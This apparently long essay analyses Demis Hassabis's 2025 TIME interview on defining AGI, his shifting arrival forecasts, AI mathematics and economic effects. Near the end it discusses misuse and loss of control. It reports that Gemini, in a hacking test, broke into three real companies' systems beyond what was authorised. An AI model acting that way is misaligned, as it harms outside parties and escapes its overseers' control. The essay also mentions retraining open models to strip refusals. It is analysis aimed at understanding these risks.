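# Demis Hassabis's April 2025 TIME100 interview on AGI timing and risks

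## The interview, Hassabis's definition of AGI and the future he hoped for

Demis Hassabis is a British AI researcher who co-founded the laboratory DeepMind and, according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down*, ran it as chief executive from 2010. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. In 2023 it merged DeepMind with its in-house research group, Google Brain, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined laboratory, as ITPro's *Demis Hassabis* reported at the time. In 2024 he and his colleague John Jumper shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. His lifelong aim has been artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a machine with the whole range of human mental abilities.

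On 27 April 2025 TIME published a long interview with Hassabis to mark his place on the TIME100, the magazine's annual list of influential people. The interviewer, Billy Perrigo, had last spoken to him in November 2022, a few weeks before the release of ChatGPT. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025) presents the conversation as questions and answers, with a note that TIME condensed and edited it. The editing matters slightly for close reading because an editor inserted the words "an AI" in the sentence that states Hassabis's test for AGI. They probably talked in March, since TIME photographed Hassabis in London on the 18th and Perrigo puts their meeting five months after the Nobel announcement.

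Hassabis said that AGI was maybe five to ten years off, that misuse and loss of control worried him most, and that the world needed international standards. When Perrigo pressed him, he also described the society that AGI might bring about.

Perrigo also wrote a companion profile, *Demis Hassabis Is Preparing for AI's Endgame* (2025). It uses the same quotations but also many paraphrases, which are more confident than what Hassabis said. He spoke in the interview of "potentially curing maybe all diseases", but Perrigo's paraphrase is that all human diseases "will be a thing of the past". The profile also omits an "I don't know" from his answer on democracy. The interview is therefore the better source for what Hassabis claimed. A third record from that week is a panel at the TIME100 Summit in New York on 23 April, where he appeared with the AI scholar Kate Crawford and Glenn Fogel, the head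 of Booking Holdings.

Hassabis no longer runs Google DeepMind. In August 2026, he and Pichai told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that he would become its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, while continuing to lead Alphabet's drug-discovery company, Isomorphic Labs. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the chief technology officer, took over the laboratory. Hassabis wrote that he wanted time for "the big picture" now that AGI felt close. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) was less flattering, describing the company as struggling to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic.

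### What counts as AGI

When Perrigo brought up the much shorter forecasts of OpenAI head Sam Altman and Anthropic head Dario Amodei, Hassabis replied that the answer depends partly on how AGI is defined. He said his own definition had always been "having all the cognitive capabilities humans have". At the summit, he described the range as "from creativity to reasoning", Booth reported in *AI Leaders Debate Progress, Safety, and Global Impact at TIME100 Summit*. He has kept to this definition since. In September 2026, he, Shane Legg and James Manyika launched the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays about AGI. Their opening essay defines AGI as a system showing all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, Constantin (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*.

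According to the profile, OpenAI instead defines AGI as a technology that can perform most economically valuable tasks better than humans can. Suppose a system writes software, settles insurance claims and keeps accounts better than people do, but has never had an original scientific idea. It may well already be AGI under OpenAI's definition, but Hassabis would say it isn't. OpenAI's "most" allows for some gaps, whereas a single persistent gap disqualifies a system under Hassabis's "all". In their launch essay, the institute's directors conceded that current systems still fail at some basic tasks, though they expected those gaps to close soon.

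Hassabis also accused others of watering down the definition "for various reasons, raising money" among them. He offered no evidence and named nobody, although the question was about Altman and Amodei. The incentive is real enough, since a lower bar brings AGI nearer and investors like that. But Google has investors too. Perrigo points out in the profile that AGI will take hundreds of billions of dollars, that Google must by law serve its shareholders, and that the financial promise lies in automating much of the labour behind a world economy of more than $100 trillion. That business case roughly matches OpenAI's definition of AGI. We can't judge from motives which definition is better, and a demanding one also has a commercial use, since a laboratory that has fallen behind can always answer a rival's announcement by saying that real AGI has yet to arrive.

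Hassabis's own laboratory now also uses an economic definition. In *How and when does AGI transform the economy?*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) study what happens as AI capabilities cross certain thresholds. Imas explains in a Substack summary that they define these thresholds, including "minimal AGI", by how they transform the economy. This is a sensible choice for economists. It also makes it harder to complain in general that AGI is being watered down, because a definition chosen to predict wages will differ from one chosen to recognise a scientist, even if neither is a weaker version of the other.

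Some people doubt that the term AGI is worth defending. At the summit Crawford called it "a marketing term" and complained that no benchmark exists for reaching it, though Hassabis does offer a benchmark of sorts. The economist Tyler Cowen told an audience at DeepMind that he was not convinced the concept is well defined. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, Cowen (2026) accepts that very powerful AI is coming but sees a continuum with no single point of arrival.

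### The Einstein test

Hassabis asked Perrigo whether an AI could have come up with general relativity "with the same amount of information that Einstein ...". Einstein completed this theory of gravity, in which mass and energy curve space and time, in 1915. Hassabis tied the test to the difference between solving a problem and finding one worth solving. He was "pretty sure" that AI would soon solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematical questions (one already solved) that each carry a million-dollar reward. He wanted to know whether it could think up a set of conjectures as interesting as those. He said existing AI lacked "hypothesis generation".

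The mathematical half of this has since come true. In November 2026, AI helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium problems. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists the proof with other results from the same ten days, including a candidate framework for a quantum theory of gravity and a proposed new formulation of the Standard Model of particle physics. People still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies. Hassabis's distinction still holds, because Riemann posed the question in 1859 and AI helped answer it. The physics proposals are more relevant to his test, but they are still far from being confirmed by experiments.

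Reports of the test disagree about the year at which the machine's knowledge should stop. In *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily* that draws on reporting in *Nature*, 张 (2026) writes that Hassabis proposed 1911 at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, with general relativity as the target. In *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, 程 (2026) describes a version from the same month with a 1901 cut-off, in which the machine must reproduce Einstein's 1905 papers on special relativity, the photoelectric effect, Brownian motion and E = mc². Either Hassabis has used both versions or someone has misreported one of them.

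A 1911 knowledge cutoff and a 1901 cutoff make for different tests. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and the equivalence principle, the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and Hermann Minkowski had recast special relativity as the geometry of a four-dimensional spacetime. A model with the 1911 cutoff starts from all of that and has to supply the curvature and field equations of general relativity. A model with the 1901 cutoff has none of it, but its target, special relativity, is closer to what others were already working on, since Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré were assembling much of the mathematics before Einstein's paper appeared. The interview's phrase, "the 1900s", could mean almost any point in between. It is debatable which test is harder, and passing one would not guarantee passing the other.

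Nearly every human being would also fail the test of discovering general relativity. If AGI means having the cognitive capabilities that humans have, and an ordinary person has those, then passing can't be a necessary condition. The best solution is to read "humans" as the species at its best, which includes what Einstein's brain could do. The institute's wording, "of the human brain", fits that reading. The reading also makes AGI a far higher bar than "human-level AI", the common description that Perrigo uses in his introduction. Passing the test wouldn't strictly be sufficient either. A machine might derive the field equations and still be unable to find its way around a kitchen, and Hassabis told Perrigo that true intelligence would require an understanding of the physical world.

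Several teams have tried something like the test, and 张 describes two of the attempts. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a language model called Machina Mirabilis on data from before 1900, hoping it would derive quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. He gave it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and the elevator thought experiment that led Einstein towards general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate, independent pulses, which is close to the idea of the light quantum. But it mostly failed, imitating the style of old physics texts and showing little sign of understanding how the phenomena fit together.

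It failed even with help, whereas Einstein had to notice for himself that a man in a falling elevator was worth thinking about. But there are far fewer old books than there is text for a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) to learn from, so a model trained only on them may do badly because it had too little training, not because it lacks imagination. I think Hla's result is weak evidence about the frontier models of 2026.

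The other attempt shows how hard it is to keep later knowledge out of a model. Nick Levine and colleagues built one that was supposed to know nothing after 1930, and found that it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. Archives misdate documents, and digitisation introduces errors and mixes material together. This could invalidate the Einstein test, because a model trained on even one stray textbook page from 1920 might recall the answer instead of discovering it. The whole training set would need an audit before anyone should believe a success, though a failure would still count despite a leak.

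Judges are a subtler source of leakage because they know the answer. They may see light quanta in a lucky phrase about pulses, or mark down a good theory that Einstein didn't choose. And if a model produces ten thousand hypotheses and a physicist picks out the one that resembles general relativity, the physicist has done the selecting. *Google DeepMind CEO测试AI创造力* (2026), a Chinese essay from 虎嗅网, raises a similar objection and predicts that AI will fail the 1901 version. It argues that machines can generate candidate theories in bulk but can't tell which strange one deserves years of work, and that they tend to look for repairs inside the old framework when the fault lies in a premise such as absolute time.

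Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Hassabis's own laboratory, makes the most developed argument that language models would fail. *LLMs can't jump* uses general relativity as its example. Induction draws general rules from many observations, and Zahavy thinks generative AI has mastered it. Deduction derives consequences from premises, which AI is fast learning to do. Abduction invents a new explanatory hypothesis. Induction can't account for Einstein's discovery, because he had very little data that called for a new theory of gravity. Nor could he have deduced his axioms, because they are the premises that deduction starts from. Zahavy concludes that a language model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the rest of the theory, but that it is "structurally incapable" of coming up with those assumptions itself. As a remedy, he proposes grounding models in a physically consistent simulation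 of the world.

"Structurally" is a strong word for a position paper that reasons from one historical case. An experiment by the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues offers some support. They trained an orbital-mechanics model on many simulated planetary systems that all followed Newton's laws, and it learned a different, faulty law of gravity for each. But Mullainathan also described AI's disproof of an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős in May 2026 as a real conceptual advance that introduced small new abstractions, even though it combined ideas already in the literature. The difference therefore seems to be one of degree, which counts against the view that the leap is impossible in principle.

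### Radical abundance

Hassabis wants a machine scientist because of what he thinks it would discover. "Radical abundance" is his name for an economy in which energy and resources are so cheap that they no longer hold people back. Taken apart, the argument he gave Perrigo runs like this:

1. AI helps scientists to solve fusion, optimal batteries or superconductors, and perhaps all three.
2. Energy then costs "basically zero", and it is clean.
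3. Cheap energy makes desalination cheap, which ends shortages of water. It also makes rocket fuel cheap, because seawater contains the hydrogen and oxygen.
4. Cheap rocket fuel opens up space, and asteroid mining relieves the scarcity of materials.
5. Competition for resources is therefore no longer zero-sum, meaning that one party's gain no longer has to be another's loss.

The step from a scientific solution to free energy looks weakest to me. Sunlight is free, but solar power still costs money because someone has to pay for the panels, land, cables and loans. A fusion plant would have the same problem on a larger scale. Batteries and superconductors only store and carry energy. Very cheap energy would still be a huge gain, and much of the argument still holds if "very cheap" replaces "zero", but the conclusion is then that scarcity would decrease, not end. Hassabis acknowledged that the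 infrastructure for asteroid mining would take decades, so the last steps would come well after the "10-plus years" of his best case.

### Ownership, work and democracy

Perrigo reminded Hassabis of a remark from their 2022 interview, that radical abundance should leave "less room for inequality". He objected that some people would still control the wealth while others might have no job, and asked whether redistribution on that scale would require a political revolution. Hassabis said he hadn't spent much time on the question, "although probably I increasingly should", and that top economists ought to be working on it. He then explained the energy argument. Perrigo answered that this did not address inequality, because land is finite and somebody will get rich from the asteroids. Hassabis conceded that many things are finite today and that people would probably still want power, which politics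 would have to deal with. But he maintained that scarcity of resources is a major source of conflict and inequality, though not the only one.

That narrower claim is reasonable, but it leaves most of Perrigo's objection unanswered. Cheap water and power raise everyone's minimum standard of living, but they don't determine who owns the reactors or the AI systems that designed them. Trammell and Ho, in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, warn that even if many well-paid jobs survive, the share of income going to owners of capital may rise greatly, and inequality with it. In work from Google DeepMind, Imas and his co-authors argue that AI agents good at coordinating with one another could let firms grow past their usual limit, the point at which organising work internally costs more than buying it in. Much larger firms would presumably mean more concentrated ownership.

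Hassabis was more hopeful about jobs. In the next phase, he expected people to manage sets of agents that do the mundane work, while still supplying the idea and the reason for pursuing it. He expected disruption but, as with earlier technologies, better jobs on balance. After AGI, he said, the problem becomes whether society can spread the gains fairly, followed by the question of meaning and purpose. But to pass his own test for AGI, a machine would have to supply the idea itself, so it could fill the role he leaves to people in the intermediate phase. Imas expects the effects to reach wages before employment, in which case a steady number of jobs would be poor reassurance.

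Hassabis's call for economists drew a response, partly from his own laboratory. In January 2026 Google DeepMind was recruiting a Chief AGI Economist, according to Business Today's *Google DeepMind to study how economies function after AGI* (2026), and Alex Imas now directs its research on AGI economics. In *Economic Policy for AGI*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute, Jacobs and Imas (2026) assess eleven policies for managing the disruption. They judge each policy by whether it protects people's welfare, preserves their agency and democratic power, and would hold up across different economic futures, and by whether a government could carry it out.

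A Google DeepMind research paper of the same title, *Economic Policy for AGI*, covers twenty-four interventions in scenarios ranging from mild disruption to an economy with no human labour. It recommends a phased "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax, under which the state tops up incomes below a set level and gradually withdraws the payment as earnings rise. The scores come from an automated, multi-agent evaluation, so they are structured judgement rather than evidence from trials. Still, the paper makes a specific proposal about how to distribute income, which the interview lacked. The institute publishes its essays as their authors' views, and Google has not adopted them as its own.

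In his last objection, Perrigo suggested that Western citizens won democracy largely because they could withhold their labour and threaten to overthrow the state, and that AGI might take away both powers. "Maybe," Hassabis said. He added that democracy is no panacea, that something better might exist, and that the world would need a "new political philosophy" and "a new philosophy of how to live". This is his weakest answer in the interview, because Perrigo had asked what would protect citizens during the change and Hassabis replied that the eventual outcome might be good.

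Stephen Cave, a philosopher at Cambridge, has since taken up part of the invitation. In *Principles for a New Utopianism*, Cave (2026) argues that averting catastrophe is not enough, that societies must decide which transformations they want, and that the disasters of the twentieth century are a reason for humility. His argument helps with deciding what future to aim for. For protecting people, a more practical hope is that voters will act while they still have leverage. Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* quotes Miranda Bogen of the AI Governance Lab, who expects popular resistance to economic disruption and does not expect progress to be linear. Jacobs and Imas were right to score agency separately from welfare, because a negative income tax replaces a lost wage but not the power to strike. People who live on it depend on a government that no longer needs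 their work.

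## When AGI would arrive, and how the forecasts have fared

Hassabis gave Perrigo his estimate of when AGI would arrive while explaining that international standards and cooperation were what kept him up at night. "Maybe we're five to 10 years out," he said. He added that some people expected it sooner and that an earlier arrival wouldn't surprise him, and he described the timing as "like a probability distribution". Counted from publication, his window runs from April 2030 to April 2035.

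Hassabis didn't say how likely he thought AGI was to arrive inside the window. If he thought it 90% likely, an arrival in 2028 or 2040 would be a bad miss, but if he thought it 40% likely, he expected the window to be wrong more often than not. Without that number, almost no outcome could count against him, since he had already allowed for an earlier date and his "maybe" allowed for a later one.

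In June 2025, Hassabis told WIRED that there was about a 50% chance of AGI within five to ten years. This is still ambiguous. He may have meant a 50% chance by June 2035, with an equal chance that AGI would take longer or never arrive. He may have meant a 50% chance of arrival between 2030 and 2035, in which case he presumably also gave some chance to earlier dates. A 20% chance before 2030, for example, would make the total 70% by 2035. Or he may have meant that the date by which AGI was as likely as not to have arrived fell somewhere between 2030 and 2035.

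The halfway-point reading fits best with what he said elsewhere. At Davos in January 2026, Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of *The Economist*, reminded him that a year earlier he had given AGI a 50% chance by the end of the decade. He didn't dispute it, according to a World Economic Forum transcript. Someone who gives AGI a 50% chance by 2030 can't also give it only 50% by 2035, unless he rules out the years in between. His halfway point was therefore probably near the start of the window, with a long tail of later dates, which is a bolder claim than "maybe" suggests.

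Journalists tended to report the earliest date in Hassabis's forecasts and omit the rest. *Top Google exec says AI will rival humans in just 5 years* (Burleigh, 2025) reported the WIRED interview without the 50% probability. Perrigo's introduction lists Hassabis among the researchers who think AGI will perhaps come "this decade", a period that barely overlaps with the window he gave.

### The shorter forecasts of Altman and Amodei

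Perrigo raised two rivals' forecasts with Hassabis. Altman expected AGI within Donald Trump's presidency, which ends in January 2029, and Amodei had said it could come as early as 2026. Hassabis called these forecasts "ultra-short" and turned to the definition of AGI.

Differing definitions probably do explain much of the disagreement with Altman, and events in 2026 suggest roughly how much. In September OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, though he left users to decide for themselves, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The following month Hassabis still put AGI two to three years away. Astra was already out by then, so he and Brockman disagreed about whether an existing system was good enough to count as AGI. If that is right, the choice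 of definition changes the arrival date by two or three years.

In April 2025, the gap between Altman's and Hassabis's forecasts ranged from fifteen months (January 2029 to April 2030) to more than six years. Different definitions of AGI could explain a fifteen-month gap, but not one of more than six years. The measurement is crude because Brockman was judging his own company's product on launch day. Information Age (2026) reported that a group that tested Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of how efficiently a system adapts to unfamiliar problems, saw meaningful progress but declined to call it AGI. The same article quotes Walsh, an AI researcher, who doubts that a single test for AGI will ever exist because of the "general" in the name, an objection that also applies to Hassabis's Einstein test.

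Differing definitions of AGI explain little of the gap between Amodei's forecast and Hassabis's, because both set about equally high a bar. As Minton Beddoes recalled it in Davos, Amodei forecast a model that could do everything a human can, at the level of a Nobel laureate in many fields, by 2026 or 2027. Some of the gap arises because Amodei's "as early as 2026" is the earliest plausible date, while Hassabis's "five to 10 years" is a central range. The rest is a real disagreement about how quickly AI will speed up its own development.

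In Davos, Amodei based his forecast on a feedback loop in which models that are good at coding and AI research help to build the next generation, which is better at both. He acknowledged that AI can't eliminate the time it takes to make chips and train models, but he found it very hard to see the process taking longer than a few years. Hassabis replied that coding and mathematics are easier to automate because their output is verifiable, whereas a prediction about physics or a new chemical compound may need an experiment. He wasn't sure that the loop could work without a human in it, and thought "one or two missing ingredients" might remain. They mainly disagree about whether skill at work that a computer can check will carry over to work that it can't.

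### How the date moved

Hassabis has given many dates for AGI's arrival since the start of 2025. The right-hand column shows how far off each date was when he spoke or, for the interviews, when they appeared.

| When | What he said | Dates this implies |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | "probably three to five years away" | January 2028 to January 2030 |
| April 2025 | "maybe" five to ten years | April 2030 to April 2035 |
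| June 2025 | about 50% within five to ten years | June 2030 to June 2035 |
| January 2026 | "the same kind of timeline" | 50% by the end of the decade |
| February 2026 | "maybe in the next five to eight years" | February 2031 to February 2034 |
| April 2026 | "very good chance" within five years | by April 2031 |
| May 2026 | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029 to 2031 |
| July 2026 | "a few short years" | none in particular |
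| October 2026 | two to three years | October 2028 to October 2029 |

The October 2026 forecast is much earlier than the one in the TIME interview. The new window closes six months before the old one opens, and its midpoint is April 2029 rather than October 2032. If Hassabis had kept his original forecast, the wait until the midpoint would have shrunk from seven and a half years to six over the eighteen months between the two forecasts, but it shrank to two and a half.

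Compared with January 2025, though, the October 2026 range has only narrowed. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis* (Kantrowitz, 2025), an interview published that January, quotes him as saying "three to five years", which implies a window that fully contains the October 2026 one. Hassabis therefore moved from a window ending in January 2030 to one starting in April 2030 within about three months, without explaining why. In the January interview, Kantrowitz had just suggested "a couple years", so Hassabis was lengthening someone else's number, and perhaps he doesn't keep a precise figure in his head. His forecast shortens dramatically when measured from April 2025, but most of that shift disappears when it is measured from three months earlier.

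The figures from early 2026 are just as inconsistent. While Hassabis was saying at Davos that his timeline had not changed, heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO* reported that he expected AGI in five to ten years "at the earliest", which would make five years a minimum. At a summit in Delhi in February he said five to eight years, according to Business Today (2026), while Outlook Business' *AGI among Most Momentous Periods in Human History, Requires Careful Navigation* (2026) quotes him as saying "maybe within the next five years". The Delhi range starts ten months later than the one he gave TIME.

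Hassabis has described the forecast as constant. On the 20VC podcast in April 2026, he traced it to 2010, when his co-founder Shane Legg predicted that AGI would take twenty years, and said "we're pretty much on track", as The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* reports. This roughly matches the table, where most of the ranges include or touch 2030. In October 2026, he gave a window that ends before 2030 for the first time.

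Hassabis explained a change in his forecast most fully in May 2026. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO*, he still broadly expected AGI around 2030 but had begun to see 2029 as possible, because he was more confident that the industry had found the right technical path. That week he told a Stanford audience that agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks, had become "genuinely useful" that year, and that several things he had thought further off were coming together. McDowell (2026) published the Stanford conversation on 18 June, so some later accounts date it to June. The automatic transcript renders "2030 plus or minus a year" as "20, 30 plus or minus a year".

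Useful agents are good evidence that AI is about to do a lot of paid work. They are weaker evidence about AGI as Hassabis defines it, which depends on whether a machine can come up with the right question. Only a month earlier, he had told 20VC that AI was "a bit overhyped" for the coming year and that the returns from scaling, or training bigger models on more data and computing power, were somewhat smaller than at first. He admitted to Axios that he had called this moment the "foothills of the singularity" partly to provoke governments and economists into preparing. His public dates are best read with that purpose in mind, although it doesn't make them insincere.

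In July, Hassabis wrote in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay on regulation, that AGI was "probably only a few short years away", a forecast too vague to commit him to much. *Demis Hassabis Says AGI Arrives in 2 to 5 Years*, the AI Corner newsletter's summary of an interview with the news site Semafor, gives a range that would fit between his May and October figures.

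The October figure comes from a *Wall Street Journal* profile, in which Hassabis said "It's soon" and "I'm updating nearer and nearer." Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that the profile compared this figure with three to five years from earlier in 2026, and warns that other outlets give different earlier figures. If he gave the three-to-five-year range in April, the passage of six months alone would have shortened it to two and a half to four and a half years. His estimate would then have moved by a further half a year at the near end and a year and a half at the far end, so he had mainly become more confident that AGI won't take long.

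What persuaded him is unclear. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) attributes the change partly to Isomorphic Labs, which had raised $2.1 billion in May and planned to apply for its first human trial by the end of the year. In February the company had reported that its drug-design system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest cases of proteins binding to drug-like molecules. Such progress would be a strange reason to expect AGI sooner, because a specialised system can become excellent at chemistry without becoming more general. The article quotes Hassabis on drugs and on AGI, but no quotation connects the two.

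### Millennium problems, code and automated research

The smaller predictions in the interview are easier to check. In the most striking one, Hassabis was "pretty sure" AI could soon solve one of the Millennium Prize problems. On 20 November 2026, nineteen months after publication, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

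The hypothesis, from 1859, is about the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. According to the hypothesis, all the function's non-trivial zeros lie on a single line, which limits how far the number of primes up to any point can stray from a smooth estimate. Alpöge's proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

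Hassabis's prediction therefore came true, though he said "we have systems that can" do this soon, and if "we" meant Google DeepMind, Anthropic did it first. The proof also still involved a mathematician, Levent Alpöge. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

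The proof doesn't meet Hassabis's bar for AGI because he asked for new conjectures, and Riemann had already posed this one. A computer can check whether a proof is correct, so an AI system can make millions of attempts with a reliable signal of success, but no program can check whether a conjecture is worth a century of other people's effort. The two skills do overlap, since long proofs often depend on finding intermediate statements that nobody had thought to prove. If mathematicians use ideas from Alpöge and Claude's proof for other purposes, that will be some evidence of the creativity Hassabis was asking for.

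There is little direct evidence yet of AI generating important hypotheses. The physics proposals that VentureBeat listed alongside the proof are hypotheses of the right kind, but they have not yet been tested by experiment. Hassabis wasn't satisfied as of October. InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026) reports that he believes AGI, unlike today's models, will have to think consistently and offer original ideas. However, it takes a long time to establish that a conjecture is good, so even if an AI had produced a great one in 2026, people might not have recognised it yet.

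Hassabis also predicted that coding assistants, "pretty good" in 2025, would be "very good" by 2026, and they were. In January 2026 Amodei said in Davos that some of Anthropic's engineers no longer wrote any code and only edited what the model wrote. He thought models might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of a software engineer's work end to end. By the end of the year AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories. If anything, Hassabis was too cautious, though "very good" is a vague standard that was easy to meet.

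Perrigo then asked how far away an automated researcher that could "contribute meaningfully to AI research" was. Hassabis thought it was a few years away. He said AI couldn't yet match the best programmers at "laying out a beautiful structure for an operating system". If a few years means about three, the deadline is around 2028, and whether the forecast has already come true depends on what counts as a meaningful contribution.

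On a loose reading, AI was contributing within months. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and improves algorithms, found faster ways to multiply matrices, the main calculation in training and running AI models. Hassabis stressed its limits in July 2025, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*. He said that it worked well when people gave it a specific target, and that people still made various decisions along the way. He considered an instruction like "make a better version of yourself" too unconstrained, and he doubted that such a system could have invented the transformer, the 2017 design behind modern language models.

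In May 2026 Hassabis described "soft self-improvement" to Axios, meaning that coding agents made engineers much more productive but the systems were not yet improving on their own. AI has since taken on a growing share of the laboratories' research, so the loose version of this forecast came true early. No AI system has yet chosen its own research problems and made an advance as large as the transformer, but his forecast does not run out until about 2028.

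### Short dates and missing breakthroughs

Sceptics' best argument comes from Hassabis's own interviews. In January 2025 he told Kantrowitz that AGI was three to five years off. Moments earlier he had said that AI still lacked reasoning, hierarchical planning (breaking a large goal into smaller ones), long-term memory and consistency, and that it was "pretty far away" from inventing hypotheses.

Researchers were already publishing on some of these problems in the early 1990s. Forecasting the five problems one at a time also makes solving all of them look less likely. If each has an 80% chance of being solved within five years, and the five are independent, the chance of solving them all in that time is about 33%.

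But the gaps probably aren't independent. A single advance, or simply more scaling, might close several at once. Hassabis told Fridman that it was "kind of 50/50" whether AGI needed new ideas or whether scaling up existing methods would be enough, and that Google DeepMind put about half its resources into each. This fits his other numbers quite well. If scaling has an even chance of being enough, and would produce AGI by about 2030, then AGI has roughly a 50% chance by 2030 before counting any breakthroughs. Hassabis didn't present this as the reasoning behind his forecast, but it shows that he can list several gaps and still consistently expect AGI soon.

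Hassabis has also rejected the view of Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who regards language models as a dead end. In an interview on CMSWire, Hassabis said the only question was whether they would be a key component of AGI or the only one. If they are a key component, researchers can add to something that already works, which should be quicker than starting again.

Comparing Hassabis's lists of what AI lacks offers a partial test of this optimism. The list he gave Kantrowitz in January 2025 included reasoning, planning, memory and consistency. In April 2026, The Decoder reported that he thought AI lacked long-term planning, better memory, greater consistency and continuous learning, the ability to go on learning after training. Reasoning was no longer on the list, but continuous learning was new. At that pace, 2029 looks ambitious for AGI.

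The best reply to the sceptics is that progress may speed up. Coding agents already make the laboratories' engineers more productive, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis after 167 years suggests that a problem's age is now a weaker guide to how much longer it will remain unsolved. If AI can do the same for memory or planning, Hassabis's list could shrink quickly. Both are promising targets because researchers can measure whether a new method works. Originality is much harder to measure, and his definition of AGI depends on it most. His evidence for moving his dates earlier, mostly better agents and more useful tools, doesn't show that originality is two or three years away.

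## Misuse and loss of control

When Perrigo asked for the worst case, Hassabis named two risks, misuse and loss of control. Misuse is harm from people or states who use a capable AI system for harmful ends, and he had in mind everyone from lone individuals to "rogue nations". It can happen even when the system works exactly as its makers intended. Loss of control, which he called "AGI risk itself", is harm from a system that acts autonomously in ways its developers can't direct, understand or stop, and it can happen without anyone intending harm.

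Perrigo objected that this wasn't a worst-case scenario. Hassabis then said more about misuse, adding that people could use systems built to find cures to find toxins instead. He never described what losing control of an AGI would look like, beyond saying that science fiction had covered the worst case a lot.

Some real failures fall between misuse and loss of control. In May 2026, Google's Gemini model broke into the systems of three real companies during a test of its hacking ability, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). An outside firm, Irregular, ran the test as a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model must retrieve hidden information from a fictional company. The fictional company shared its name with a real one, and the test environment had an unintended internet connection.

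This case fits best as a mild loss of control. Google hadn't authorised attacks on real companies, and Irregular says it notified the laboratories only in late July, too late for Google to stop what Gemini had done in May. Gemini had no aim of its own and was pursuing the task it had been given, which shows that a system can escape direction while doing what someone asked. The case wasn't misuse, because nobody involved wanted to harm the three companies. Keeping Gemini away from criminals would not have prevented the attacks, since the people using it were trying to find out whether it was dangerous.

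### Access for good actors but not bad ones

Hassabis called misuse "a really hard conundrum". Scientists need access to powerful models to cure diseases, but the same access would help someone who wants to cause one. His toxin example shows why a developer can't simply remove the dangerous capability. Drug-design software has to predict which molecules would poison a patient so that chemists can discard them, and a poisoner could use the same predictions to choose a toxin. The developer therefore has to decide which users to trust. A poisoner would still need materials, equipment and skill to make the toxin, so restricting the model is only one of several barriers.

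In the companion profile, Perrigo writes that Hassabis favours testing models for dangerous capabilities, releasing them gradually to more users with effective guardrails, and keeping the weights of the most powerful ones private. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run it. Testing finds the dangers that testers thought to look for, and gradual release can reveal others while there are still few users. But finding a danger after release is useful only if the developer can withdraw the model, which it can't do once the weights are public.

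DeepSeek and Meta had published the weights of leading models when Perrigo wrote, and there is a good case for doing so. Outside researchers can examine an open-weight model directly instead of relying on its maker's account. A hospital or small country that builds on one doesn't have to fear that a company abroad will raise the price or cut off access. Users can also keep their data on their own machines, an advantage Hassabis claimed for small models that run on a single device. And if a few companies hold the only copies of the most capable systems, they gain the kind of power that worried Perrigo when he asked about inequality.

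Hassabis's own career provides another argument for openness. DeepMind released AlphaFold freely, and researchers have used it in work on malaria vaccines and cancer. But AlphaFold has a single narrow skill, so its makers could assess the dangers. A general model has thousands of skills, and its developer can't release only the harmless ones. Users with the weights can also retrain a model to remove its refusals. A company can't undo a release but can publish later if it was too cautious, which favours waiting with frontier models. This reason is much weaker for a model that adds little to what people can already download, so the dispute is mainly about how much each release adds.

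In a July 2026 interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, Hassabis called current AI-driven cyber risks "warning shots". He warned that within 18 months, by January 2028, those cyber capabilities and far graver biological and nuclear ones could be in open models beyond any government's control. The warning suits a company that sells access to closed models, but he added that the laboratories' own future models would bring risks too.

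If he is right, keeping a model's weights private mainly delays the spread of its capabilities. The hacking skills that closed models had in July 2026 would reach open models within a year and a half, however careful Google was. The delay is useful if defenders use it to fix their systems. His broader proposal, a US-led Standards Body to test frontier models, would cover both open and closed models.

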